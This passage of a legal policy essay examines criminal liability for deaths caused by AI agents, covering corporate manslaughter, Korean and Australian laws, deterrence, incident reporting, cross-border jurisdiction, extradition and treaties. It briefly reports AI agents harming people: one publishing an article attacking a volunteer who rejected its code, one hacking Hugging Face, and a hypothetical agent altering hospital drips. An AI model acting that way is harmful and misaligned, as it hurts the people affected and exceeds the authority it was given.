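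In *Patient Safety and Organisational Accountability* (2026), Bennett and Alghrani blame the structure of the offence. A large trust divides responsibility for safety among its board, committees, divisions and wards, so it is hard to show which senior managers contributed to a death. They would amend the Act so that "senior management" expressly includes people who control safety-critical systems, such as staffing and incident handling. That wording might cover the operations manager in the hospital case who switched off nurse approval.

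Punishing a trust is also awkward, because a fine large enough to deter it takes money from patients. Bennett and Alghrani would make a remedial order the normal sentence, with an improvement plan, protected funding and an independent monitor who reports to the court. By 2021 no court had made a remedial order under the Act. Roper takes this as a good sign, because inspectors should have ordered improvements long before a trial. That reasoning applies less well to AI agents, because no inspectorate routinely checks their permissions.

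### South Korea threatens the boss with prison

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act holds the people who run a business personally responsible for fatal accidents caused by poor safety measures. They face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $750,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). The law initially exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and about 837,000 of them came under it in January 2024.

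The exemption allowed researchers to compare firms that faced the threat of prosecution with firms that did not. Park, Woo and Lee, writing in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, used national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023 to test whether injuries and deaths fell more in the firms the Act covered. They found no statistically significant reduction in either, though rates of occupational disease did fall in construction. The study includes only two years of enforcement, so it could have missed a modest or delayed effect. Some exempt firms may also have improved early because they knew the law would soon apply to them.

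The labour ministry's figures are no more encouraging. The ministry counted 683 deaths in 2021, 644 in 2022 and 598 in 2023, but Kim (2024) reported that the government did not attribute the latest fall to the Act. Nearly all the improvement was in exempt workplaces, where deaths fell from 435 in 2021 to 354 in 2023. Workplaces covered by the Act had 248 deaths in 2021, 256 in 2022 and 244 in 2023.

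Korean workplaces had also been getting safer for two decades before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) uses a different count, based on insurance records, and shows the death rate falling from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. Construction deaths continued to fall under the Act, from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, but Bizhankook attributes part of the drop to a recession in the industry. The 20 largest builders had 33 deaths in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to Daeryun Law.

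The results may be weak because few convicted bosses go to prison. About nine in ten of the defendants who received prison terms at first instance had them suspended, according to 장's *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (2026). Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, 36 received suspended sentences and one went straight to prison.

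Repeated deaths do not always lead to prison either. Five workers died at SeAH Besteel's plant in Gunsan after the Act took effect. In November 2026 a court gave the company's former chief executive a suspended two-year sentence, according to 김's *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (2026).

The heaviest sentence under the Act followed a fire that killed 23 people at Aricell's lithium battery factory in June 2024. A court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years. An appeal court cut this to four years after acquitting him of charges about emergency exits (Xinhua (2026), *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO*). In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the four-year sentence, along with seven years for his son, a senior executive, and a fine of 800 million won for the company (Jung (2026), *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over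 fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*).

Another possible reason is that companies responded with paperwork. Soon after the Act took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described firms concentrating on records to protect their executives if somebody died. Such records can be useful if they make managers notice a hazard, but preparing them takes time that could be spent removing hazards.

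### Australia's industrial manslaughter laws

The Australian Capital Territory introduced the country's first industrial manslaughter offence in 2004. Queensland followed in 2017, and by the end of 2024 every state and territory had one. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison in Queensland and 25 in Victoria.

Queensland won its first conviction in 2020, after a reversing forklift crushed a worker at Brisbane Auto Recycling. The court fined the company A$3 million and gave its two directors suspended prison sentences for a separate offence of recklessness. In 2022 Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small electrical repair business, became the first individual convicted there and was sentenced to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. As in Britain, the early convictions involved small businesses whose owners were close to the accident.

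From 2019 to 2024, Australia recorded about 170 to 200 workplace deaths a year, with no clear trend. The states introduced their industrial manslaughter laws at different times, which should help researchers separate the effect of the laws from national trends, but nobody seems to have published a convincing comparison. Australian courts have shown that they will use the offence, but it isn't yet clear whether it saves lives.

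### The price of cutting corners

Economists explain deterrence with a calculation like the Learned Hand formula for negligence. Suppose a company cares only about money and can gain *G* by leaving out a precaution. Leaving it out raises the chance of a death by *d*. If someone dies, the chance of a conviction is *c* and the fine is *F*. The company will leave out the precaution if

G > d × c × F

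For example, a developer could earn an extra £5 million by releasing an AI agent without a final round of tests. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a death by 10 percentage points, and one such death in five leads to a conviction. If the fine is £20 million, the top of the normal English range for corporate manslaughter, the expected fine is 10% of 20% of £20 million, or £400,000. The developer would still gain £4.6 million on average. If the fine is €225,000, the French maximum imposed on both Airbus and Air France, the expected fine is €4,500.

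To make the tests worthwhile in this example, the fine would have to exceed £250 million. English courts can impose unlimited fines but have never come close to that amount. In October 2026 South Korea's parliament approved charges of up to 5% of operating profit for companies with three or more deaths, according to 최's *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?* (2026). A developer would need an operating profit of more than £5 billion for a 5% charge to exceed £250 million. Many AI developers make losses, so a similar rule for them would also need a minimum charge.

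The calculation leaves out compensation, lost customers and the fear of prison, all of which make cutting corners less attractive. It also assumes that managers know the odds. A manager who is sure that nothing will go wrong treats *d* as zero, so no fine would deter him.

In this formula, raising the chance of conviction has the same effect as raising the fine by the same proportion. In practice, the likelihood of being caught may matter more. In 2014 the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues systematically reviewed research on deterring corporate crime and found little evidence that legal punishment works on its own. Regulation with regular inspections looked more promising, and combining measures such as inspections, education and penalties had the most consistent effect. Many of the studies were weak, and they covered offences as different as pollution and fraud.

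Stronger studies of American workplaces support the case for inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that regulators had randomly chosen to inspect with similar ones they had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Johnson (2020) studied the American safety agency's practice of issuing a press release when a penalty exceeded a certain amount. A press release improved other workplaces nearby as much as about 210 inspections would have.

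Johnson's finding is the best evidence here that punishing one company can influence others. It suggests that courts should use publicity orders more often. But the press releases Johnson studied reported violations that inspectors had found, often before anyone was hurt, and they appeared much sooner than a manslaughter verdict usually does.

### Will people stop reporting mistakes?

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine object that prosecutions can make accidents more likely. An airline learns about most dangers from staff who report near misses, including their own mistakes. If a report can become evidence against the person who wrote it, fewer people will write one, and the airline may not discover a fault until it causes a fatal accident.

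In the Lion Steel case, prosecutors relied heavily on six years of correspondence in which insurers, brokers and safety consultants had raised concerns. One broker's director admitted that such warnings were often "hyped up" to get clients' attention. A company that has read about the case might ask its consultants to raise concerns by phone to avoid creating a written record. Bennett and Alghrani likewise argue that prosecuting individual clinicians for gross negligence manslaughter discourages openness and learning.

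The best-known figures come from air traffic control. After Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, incident reports fell by about half, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. In 2001, Denmark instead gave controllers who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment, and reports rose from about 15 the year before to 980 in the first year. The Danish increase is too large to dismiss as chance, but neither example had a comparison group, and a change in the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents followed.

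Aviation's answer is "just culture", which a 2014 European Union regulation defines as a culture in which staff are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers generally may not penalise someone for an incident they reported, unless the person acted deliberately or showed a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk. Prosecutors can still pursue the worst cases under national criminal law.

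English manslaughter puts the limit in nearly the same place, which is another argument for requiring gross negligence. In Germany or Italy, where ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction, someone who reports an honest mistake after a death has more reason to fear prosecution. Even in England, however, the vagueness that Misra's lawyers complained about harms safety as well as fairness, because people deciding whether to file a report cannot be sure how a jury would judge them.

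The law could reduce that problem by barring prosecutors from using a report against the person who wrote it. They could still prove their case with other evidence. The engineer in the hospital case could describe the two altered drips without fearing that her report would be used against her. The rule should not protect a director who reads her report and ignores it, since he has reported nothing, and the report may be the best proof that he knew.

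Protecting a company from having its own reports used against it in court is harder to justify than protecting an employee. If publishing findings like Anthropic's about its hacking tests could lead to a manslaughter charge, the next company might decide not to search its records. But if reporting a fault made the report unusable in court, a company might report every dangerous fault just to gain immunity. A sensible compromise would be to reduce the penalty if a company promptly discloses a fault and increase it if the company conceals one. Britain's self-driving vehicle law increases the penalty when false or missing safety information is connected with a death.

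### Large AI developers are not ordinary employers

The workplace evidence applies best to organizations that use AI agents, such as hospitals and warehouses. They are employers like those in the Korean study, with the same inspectors and the same pressure to save staff time. There is little reason to expect the threat of prosecution to work much better when the hazard is software instead of a forklift.

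The evidence for the largest developers is thinner and mostly discouraging. British prosecutors have rarely won convictions against large organisations, and deaths at Korea's biggest builders did not fall. A large company's structure can also make it harder to link its leader to an accident. The first case under the Korean Act concerned a quarry collapse two days after the law took effect. In February 2026 a court acquitted the chairman of the quarry's owner, Sampyo, because it found too little evidence that he had ordered or condoned the dangerous digging. Asia Business Daily notes that the company had a separate chief executive.

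The threat of prosecution could be more effective against AI developers than against builders. There are only a few developers, so a regulator could inspect each one far more often than Korean officials can visit 837,000 small businesses. Developers also have more direct control over some hazards. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use a mathematical model to show that making executives more liable does not necessarily reduce accidents, and that the effect depends on how much control they have over their workers. A developer can block an AI agent from changing a drip's speed in every hospital at once, whereas a builder cannot make every worker clip on a harness. But the developer has much less control over how the agent uses the permissions it keeps.

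The Korean "bulletproof documents" are another reason not to treat an AI company's safety framework as proof that the company took care. Prosecutors would do more for safety by asking whether the company ran the tests it had promised, who saw the results and whether anyone had the authority to stop the release.

An AI developer may also gain much more from cutting corners than a building firm would. If releasing a model a month early is worth £1 billion to a developer, then at the odds in the earlier example, the fine would have to be £50 billion to deter it, which many developers could not pay. The threat of prison does not depend on what the company can afford, but the Korean sentences suggest that executives will take it less seriously if judges nearly always suspend the term.

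## Which country could prosecute, and could it get hold of the defendant?

Executives have little to fear from a prison sentence in a country that cannot arrest them. Suppose the agent in the hospital case worked across borders. Its developer is in California. A company in Dublin uses it to run infusion pumps remotely for private clinics around Europe, and the company's operations manager switches off the requirement for nurse approval. The software runs on rented servers in Singapore. The patient who dies is a French woman at a clinic in Milan.

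### Who could claim the case

To try a case, a country needs a recognised link to the crime, called a ground of jurisdiction. Usually the link is that the act or the harm occurred on its territory. Many countries also try their own citizens for serious crimes committed abroad, and some try foreigners who harm their citizens there.

Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an American in Romania who takes over a computer in Bulgaria and uses it to extort money from an Italian on holiday in Malta. He suggests treating cyberspace partly like the high seas, where a ship's flag and the nationalities of the people involved can decide which country has jurisdiction. A death caused by an infusion pump is easier to locate, because the patient was in Milan.

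Italy therefore has the strongest claim. The law firm Willkie explains that Italian law treats a crime as committed in Italy if either the act or its harmful effect occurs there. Ireland could claim the manager's case because she acted in Dublin. If she is an Irish citizen, an 1861 statute inherited from British rule also lets Irish courts try her for manslaughter committed abroad. California could rely on the director's decision to postpone the lock, but its prosecutors would have no local victim. Singapore has the weakest claim because people there only kept the servers running.

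France could prosecute because the victim was French, the same ground on which a Paris court tried Swiftair, a Spanish airline, over a crash in Mali. But other countries may not accept this ground. In 2019 a French court convicted Ian Bailey, a British journalist living in Ireland, of murdering a French television producer in County Cork. Irish courts refused three times to hand him over, at first partly because Ireland had no matching power to try foreigners for killings abroad.

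### How far British law reaches

British prosecutors could not use the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* over a fatal injury suffered in Milan. Section 28 requires the injury to occur in the UK or its territorial waters, on a UK-registered ship or a British-controlled aircraft or hovercraft, or in certain offshore areas such as oil installations. The person can die elsewhere. The Act would have applied to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium, because it was a British ship.

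The CPS points out that a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter wherever it is incorporated. A Californian developer could therefore be guilty if its agent killed a patient in Manchester. But a Manchester developer could not be guilty if its agent killed a patient in Milan, even if its managers had cancelled every safety test.

The position of individuals is different, because English courts can also try British citizens for manslaughter committed abroad. That matters for section 250, which makes a company guilty of a senior manager's crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies the section to foreign companies unless all of the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence if the conduct had been its own.

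Suppose the Californian developer's product director is British. If he approved the release from the company's London office, some of the conduct took place in the UK and the exception does not apply. If he did everything in California, the company would probably be safe, because the rule about manslaughter abroad covers British citizens, not Californian companies. Reed Smith, another law firm, warns that foreign companies can be liable even without a registered presence in the UK. It also assumes that gross negligence manslaughter can pass to a company in this way, a question no English court has yet decided.

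### Italy's trials of foreign managers

On 29 June 2009 a freight train carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed in the station at Viareggio, in Tuscany. The gas caught fire and killed 32 people. An axle had broken on a tank wagon leased from the GATX group, and Jungenthal, a German workshop, had serviced it. People in Germany and Austria had therefore made some of the important decisions, much as the director made the decision about the lock in California.

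Italian prosecutors charged 33 people with negligently causing a rail disaster, deaths, injuries and a fire. The trial court convicted 23 of them. Managers at GATX received the heaviest sentences, nine and a half years, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano.

In 2021 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed that Italy could try foreign companies for offences committed on its territory, but it annulled the convictions of two GATX companies and Jungenthal, according to Pirola Pennuto Zei's *Infografica BE COMPLIANT settembre 2021* (2021). The corporate offence required a breach of workplace safety rules, and the court did not accept that such a breach had caused these deaths. Without the breach as an aggravating factor, the time limit on the manslaughter charges had also run out, but the charge of negligently causing a rail disaster remained.

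By 2024 twelve defendants were still appealing, seven of whom had worked for GATX or Jungenthal. Their sentences ranged from about four years and five months for a workshop employee to six years for two managing directors (L'Unione Sarda's *Viareggio massacre*). On 25 June 2026 the Court of Cassation dismissed the last appeals, which made the convictions of Mauro Moretti, the former head of the state railways, and ten others final (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Viareggio massacre* (2026)). Moretti then gave himself up to serve five years (l'Adige's *Strage di Viareggio, l’ex ad delle Ferrovie Moretti si è costituito* (2026)). By early December there appeared to be no public report that any of the foreign defendants had started a sentence.

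The prosecution that followed the 2007 fire at ThyssenKrupp's Turin steelworks suggests what may happen to defendants who are abroad. The final Italian sentences were nine years and eight months for Harald Espenhahn, the German chief executive of the Italian business, and six years and ten months for his colleague Gerald Priegnitz. Neither man returned to Italy to serve his sentence, according to TerninRete, a local news site. Marco Pucci, an Italian manager, went to prison in May 2016.

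Germany can hand over a citizen to serve a foreign sentence only if the citizen agrees, so Italy had to ask Germany to carry out the sentences. A court in Essen accepted the request in early 2019, but both men appealed (news agency ANSA (2019)). Germany would not impose more than its own maximum for negligent homicide. In July 2020 Espenhahn was due to begin a five-year term, about half the Italian one (ANSA (2020)). More than 12 years had passed since the fire, although Germany and Italy are close partners with very similar laws on negligent killing.

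### Extradition for carelessness

Under the rule of dual criminality, a country extradites someone only for conduct that is a crime in both that country and the one requesting extradition. Judges usually look at what the person did, not at what each country calls the offence. The US Supreme Court took that approach in *Collins v. Loisel* in 1922.

Italy would ask Ireland for the manager through a European arrest warrant, a faster form of extradition within the EU. Courts skip the dual criminality test for 32 listed kinds of serious crime, which include murder but not careless killing. An Irish judge would therefore apply the test and ask whether the manager's conduct would also be a crime in Ireland, where manslaughter requires gross negligence. It probably would be, because she had read about the fault and removed the safeguard anyway.

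The director in California is harder to extradite. An Italian court could convict him for ordinary negligence, but involuntary manslaughter in California generally requires something close to gross negligence. If Italy's request alleged only a poor decision about a lock, an American judge should refuse it. Italian prosecutors would therefore need evidence of gross negligence to extradite him, even though they could convict him without it. An English request to Germany would not have this difficulty, because conduct that is grossly negligent would also meet Germany's lower standard of ordinary negligence.

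Article 437-bis, Italy's new offence of leaving out AI safeguards, would be even less useful against him if nobody had been hurt, because California has no general crime of endangering people by supervising an AI system badly.

A warrant within the EU can fail for other reasons. Ireland's Supreme Court refused in 2007, and again in 2012, to surrender Ciarán Tobin, an Irishman whom a Hungarian court had convicted in his absence of killing two children by negligent driving. The first refusal rested on an Irish rule, since changed, that allowed surrender only of people who had fled, and Tobin had left Hungary with permission. He went back voluntarily in 2014. Canestrini's *(Non-)Extradition in the Nord Stream Case* describes how Italy's Court of Cassation stopped the surrender of a Ukrainian suspect to Germany in October 2025, although Italy handed him over after a second hearing.

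American executives are further protected because the US government makes the final decision on extradition. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. Police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, when he visited Bhopal a few days later, but released him on bail, and he flew home. India charged him with culpable homicide and in 2003 requested his extradition. The United States refused the following year, and he died in 2014 without standing trial. In 2010 an Indian court sentenced seven Indian managers to two years in prison for causing death by negligence.

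In the Milan case, the manager in Dublin is again the more likely defendant, which would be unfair if the director had hidden the altered drips from her.

No country can extradite a company, but an Italian court can try one in its absence if it has received proper notice. The practical effect of a conviction is then limited to the money Italy can collect from the company and the activities it can forbid.

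### Records in other countries

At Viareggio the most important evidence was a broken axle, which Italian experts could examine. In the Milan case they would have the pump, but the engineer's report on her 200 trials and the messages about postponing the lock would be in California. The record of who switched off nurse approval would be in Dublin, and the agent's logs would be in Singapore.

Italian police cannot search an office in San Francisco. Prosecutors have to ask for the evidence through mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one government to another, and an American court may have to approve the search. An American presidential review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfill such requests. Companies routinely delete old logs, so the prosecutors would need to ask quickly for the records to be preserved.

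They would also want to run safety tests on the agent, and would need the developer to supply the version that was running when the patient died. A Californian developer could resist by arguing that the software contains trade secrets.

Since August 2026 an EU regulation has made some of this easier by allowing prosecutors in one member state to order many online service providers to hand over customers' data within ten days, wherever the servers are. If the Dublin company stored its logs with a large cloud provider, Italy might not need Singapore's help. The regulation is much less useful for obtaining a developer's internal test results, which are not customers' data.

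### Convictions in absence and unpaid fines

If the director refused to travel, Italy could try him in his absence, as long as he knew about the trial. American courts generally treat such a foreign conviction as only an accusation, so Italy would still have to produce evidence against him at an extradition hearing.

English courts will not extradite someone convicted in his absence unless he deliberately stayed away from the trial or can have a retrial. Section 246 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which did not take effect when the Act passed, would treat a defendant as present if a lawyer represented him. That change would matter to company directors, who can usually afford to send a lawyer.

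Italian courts have convicted many people whom Italy never imprisoned. In 2011 a military tribunal in Rome gave life sentences to three former German soldiers for a massacre of 184 civilians in 1944 (JURIST, *Italy court sentences Ex-Nazi soldiers to life imprisonment*, 2011). Blitz Quotidiano reported that Germany had always refused to surrender people convicted of such massacres. In 2009 a Milan court convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA staff, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric. They were all tried in their absence, and the United States did not hand any of them over.

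A conviction can still restrict someone's travel. One of those Americans, Sabrina De Sousa, was arrested at Lisbon airport in 2015 and was nearly sent to Italy before the Italian president reduced her sentence. These were all intentional crimes, and governments had political reasons to protect some of the defendants. But an executive convicted of negligent homicide would face the same risk at European airports, which could be a serious problem if they sell software in Europe.

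Fines are even easier to avoid. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and American courts still follow that principle. EU countries are supposed to collect each other's criminal fines, so Italy has a reasonable chance of getting money from the Dublin company. Italy could collect little from a Californian developer that kept no money or property in Europe.

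Even regulatory fines can be hard to enforce against a foreign company. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022, and other European authorities have imposed similar penalties. The company says it has no place of business in the EU, and privacy campaigners say it has ignored the fines. In October 2025 one group, noyb, asked Austrian prosecutors to pursue the company and its managers under criminal law, because managers can be arrested when they travel.

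### Open models, anonymous operators and hostile states

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it. The developer cannot see what people do with it, switch it off or force them to install a safety update.

Suppose the Dublin company had built its own scheduling agent from such a model. A manslaughter charge against the model's developer would almost certainly fail, because the developer never dealt with the clinic or gave the software control of a drip, and another company's deliberate choices came between the release and the death. The Dublin company would be both developer and deployer of the agent, and prosecutors should concentrate on it.

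A developer that cannot recall its model has more reason to test it before release. The case against the developer would be stronger if its own tests had revealed an obvious danger to life that later users were unlikely to notice or correct. Even then, if the developer was a loose group of volunteers in ten countries with nobody clearly in charge of the release, prosecutors might struggle to find a defendant.

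Deployers can be hard to find too. Someone can rent a server under a false name, pay in cryptocurrency and leave an agent running. In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Its operator later came forward, but only anonymously. If such an agent killed someone, investigators would have to follow payment and login records through several countries. Prosecutors might instead charge the hosting company or the model's developer because they are easier to find, but would still need evidence that the company they charged was grossly negligent.

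Other defendants can be identified but live in countries that will not hand them over. China does not extradite its own citizens, so a foreign prosecutor would have to wait for a Chinese executive to travel. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver's airport in December 2018. The United States had accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. A Canadian judge rejected her argument that the alleged conduct would not have been a crime in Canada. But China had detained two Canadians within days of her arrest, and released them only when she went home in September 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors. Few governments would risk having their citizens detained in order to try someone for gross negligence.

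### Too many prosecutors

Companies worry that several countries will prosecute them for the same conduct under different rules. They often cite an Italian case involving Google. In 2006, students in Turin filmed themselves bullying a disabled classmate and uploaded the video to Google Video. Google removed it about two months later, after the police complained. Prosecutors in Milan charged four Google executives with defamation and breaches of privacy law, although none of them had made, uploaded or seen the video.

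In February 2010 a judge acquitted all four of defamation but convicted three of the privacy offence and gave them suspended six-month sentences. He accepted jurisdiction even though Google ran the service from the United States, partly because of the role of its Italian subsidiary. An appeal court acquitted the three executives in December 2012, nearly three years after their convictions, and the Court of Cassation upheld the acquittals a year later. The courts concluded that a company hosting videos had no general duty to check what users uploaded. What the executives were convicted of would not have been a crime in the United States, Google's home country.

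The case concerned privacy rather than a death, and the executives had much less warning than the director in the hospital case. It is better evidence that prosecutors can choose defendants badly than that Italy should not have had jurisdiction.

Italy has since claimed wide jurisdiction over companies too. In 2020 the Court of Cassation held that a foreign company could be liable for an offence committed in Italy even if it had no office there. It does not matter where the company makes its decisions or where its organisation failed, according to the International Bar Association's *Corporate liabilities under Italian law*. A company also cannot excuse itself on the ground that its home country does not require a compliance programme like Italy's, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo. A developer that met every Californian requirement could therefore still lack a defence in Italy.

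Di Vetta (2021), in *La responsabilità degli enti nella prospettiva dei «grandi spazi»*, argues that this goes too far and should be amended to respect the principle that states don't interfere in each other's affairs. The objection is weak when a company sells to Italian clinics, because the company chose to do business in Italy and can find out what Italian law requires. It is much stronger for the developer of an open model that somebody else brought to Italy.

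Within the EU, a final verdict in one country normally prevents another from trying the same person for the same acts. This spares the manager from separate punishments in Ireland, Italy and France, but it means the order of the trials matters. If an Irish jury acquitted her because her negligence was not gross, Italy normally could not try her for ordinary negligence. The rule does not bind the United States, so the director could in principle be tried in California after an Italian court had acquitted him.

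## How could countries make such rules work together?

Dual criminality would protect fewer careless executives if more countries punished the same conduct. Governments can commit to this by treaty, as they have for bribery.

### The treaty against foreign bribery

Until the late 1990s, many rich countries did not punish their companies for bribing officials abroad, and some let them deduct the bribes from their taxable income. The United States had banned such bribes in 1977, and American companies complained of losing contracts to rivals who could still pay them. In 1997 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and several other states agreed on the Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in 1999.

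The convention defines the crime in one sentence, essentially as intentionally offering or giving a foreign official an improper benefit, in return for official action or inaction, to win or keep business. Every country that joins must make this a crime. It must also make companies liable, but can choose how. Germany, which does not convict companies of crimes, can impose regulatory fines instead, provided they are large enough to deter. A treaty on AI would need the same flexibility, because countries differ just as much over whether a company can commit manslaughter.

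The convention also removes some obstacles to extradition. Countries must treat foreign bribery as an extraditable offence and regard the dual criminality test as met. If a country refuses to extradite someone only because he is its citizen, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors. When several countries could prosecute, any of them can require the others to discuss which is best placed to do so. Countries can also coordinate penalties against one company. *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (law.anticor.world, 2026) traces this practice to 2008, when Germany and the United States announced parallel settlements with Siemens. Similar coordination in AI cases would partly answer AI companies' complaint about facing too many prosecutors.

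Enforcement has been patchy. By the end of 2024, the 46 countries in the convention had convicted or otherwise penalised at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 civil or administrative sanctions. But 16 of the 46 had reported no sanctions. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards.

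Countries in the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention evaluate one another's laws and enforcement, and publish the results. A country cannot veto the findings about itself, but it can ignore them. *Italy's Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a follow-up review that found Italy had fully carried out 18 recommendations, partly carried out seven and not carried out 23. Spain had won convictions in only three foreign bribery cases, according to another National Law Review article.

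Political pressure can also stop a prosecution. The convention forbids countries from considering their relations with other states when they enforce it. Yet in 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. The House of Lords later ruled the decision lawful. A government could come under similar pressure if a foreign AI company supplied its army or its hospitals.

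### Can a treaty define carelessness?

Carelessness is harder to define than bribery. A payment to an official in return for a contract looks much the same in every country, but judges in Italy and England might disagree about what a reasonable person would have done.

The EU tried to align national rules in a 2005 law on pollution from ships, which required member states to penalise discharges caused by "serious negligence" but did not define the term. Shipping organisations argued in court that it was too vague. In *Intertanko* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the idea was familiar in every member state and meant an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person should have met, and could have met given their knowledge, abilities and circumstances. This is close to the test that H. L. A. Hart proposed for the forgetful signalman.

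So a treaty can define the degree of fault, but defining the duty of care is harder. International rules already limited how much oil a ship could discharge, so courts could measure a captain's conduct against them. No comparable rule specifies how a developer must test an AI agent before a hospital connects it to a drip.

A treaty on deaths caused by AI would change few criminal codes, because most of the countries compared earlier already punish grossly negligent killing. It would be useful mainly for also obliging countries to make companies liable, share evidence and prosecute suspects they won't extradite. A treaty against endangering people with AI would be much harder to agree on, because most countries would have to create a new offence like Italy's.

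### What the Council of Europe has agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 9 requires countries to ensure accountability when AI systems harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It doesn't mention negligence or require any new crime, so a country could rely on civil claims and regulatory fines.

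The treaty also gives countries some choice in how they deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine will take other measures it considers appropriate, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. In October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the UK but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which needs five ratifications to take effect.

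The organisation's crime committee had the more relevant task of drafting, by the end of 2025, a legal instrument on criminal liability for the use of AI. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) set out the committee's choices in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*. The paper uses the term "negligence dilemma" for the problem that the law seems forced to excuse every developer or convict them all. Gless and her colleagues had illustrated this problem in 2016 with an escaped tiger.

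The paper suggests countries could agree on a common threshold for criminal negligence, or on a narrow exemption for developers who followed the best current practice. Countries could also list offences for which they would stop checking dual criminality. Another option is to pass no new laws and rely on existing rules about dangerous products. The paper proposes little for companies because it treats corporate criminal liability as an old debate that AI does not change.

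None of this became law. In December 2025 the committee's working group decided that the subject was too broad for a single instrument, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026). The group turned to deepfakes, the issue that worried member states most, and in February 2026 a majority chose to write a non-binding recommendation. People who make abusive deepfakes generally do so on purpose, so the recommendation will probably contribute little on negligence.

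### The cybercrime treaties

The UN's cybercrime convention, which countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, requires them to criminalise hacking and several other offences, but only when someone commits them intentionally. It therefore has the same gap as the national hacking laws under which OpenAI could not be held liable for the attack on Hugging Face. The convention also requires countries to make companies liable for taking part in these offences, through criminal, civil or administrative law.

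The Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention on cybercrime, in force since 2004, comes slightly closer to negligence. It requires that a company be liable if poor supervision by one of its leaders allowed someone under its authority to commit a cybercrime for the company's benefit. But the person who committed the crime must still have acted intentionally, and an AI agent isn't a person.

The UN convention could be more useful for gathering evidence. It requires countries to help one another obtain electronic records about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Negligent homicide would qualify in Italy and Germany, although a country can refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. If Italy and Singapore both ratified the convention, Italian prosecutors could use it to request the agent's logs in the Milan case. The United States did not sign in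 Hanoi, so the convention would not help the prosecutors obtain the developer's test results from California. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and did not have them in early 2026. The UN's earlier convention against corruption took almost two years to get 30.

### A European rule built on safety standards

The EU can go further than a treaty because it can require member states to pass criminal laws. In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, Gless and Ligeti (2024) propose that it do so for self-driving cars. EU rules already specify how manufacturers must test automated vehicles, monitor them after sale and report incidents, but each member state decides who is criminally liable after a crash.

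One proposal is to base the criminal duty of care on technical rules. A manufacturer that skipped the required tests, or ignored reports of malfunctions, could be guilty of negligent homicide if somebody died. One that met the strict EU standards could be treated as having taken enough care, even though some risk is known to remain. One worry is that without such rules, drivers may become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong.

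The EU's treaties allow it to set minimum criminal rules where these are essential to a policy it has already harmonised. Gless and Ligeti argue that road safety qualifies. They think deaths are too serious for the EU to wait for fines and civil liability to fail, though critics could say it should try those first.

Member states may still object. In 1988 the European Commission proposed a common alcohol limit for drivers. Some governments insisted that the limit was a national matter, and the Commission eventually settled for a recommendation. Gless and Ligeti think automated driving is different because the EU already regulates the technology, whereas it has never regulated how people drive. They concede that negligence remains a "grey area" in EU law and that the EU must respect national legal traditions.

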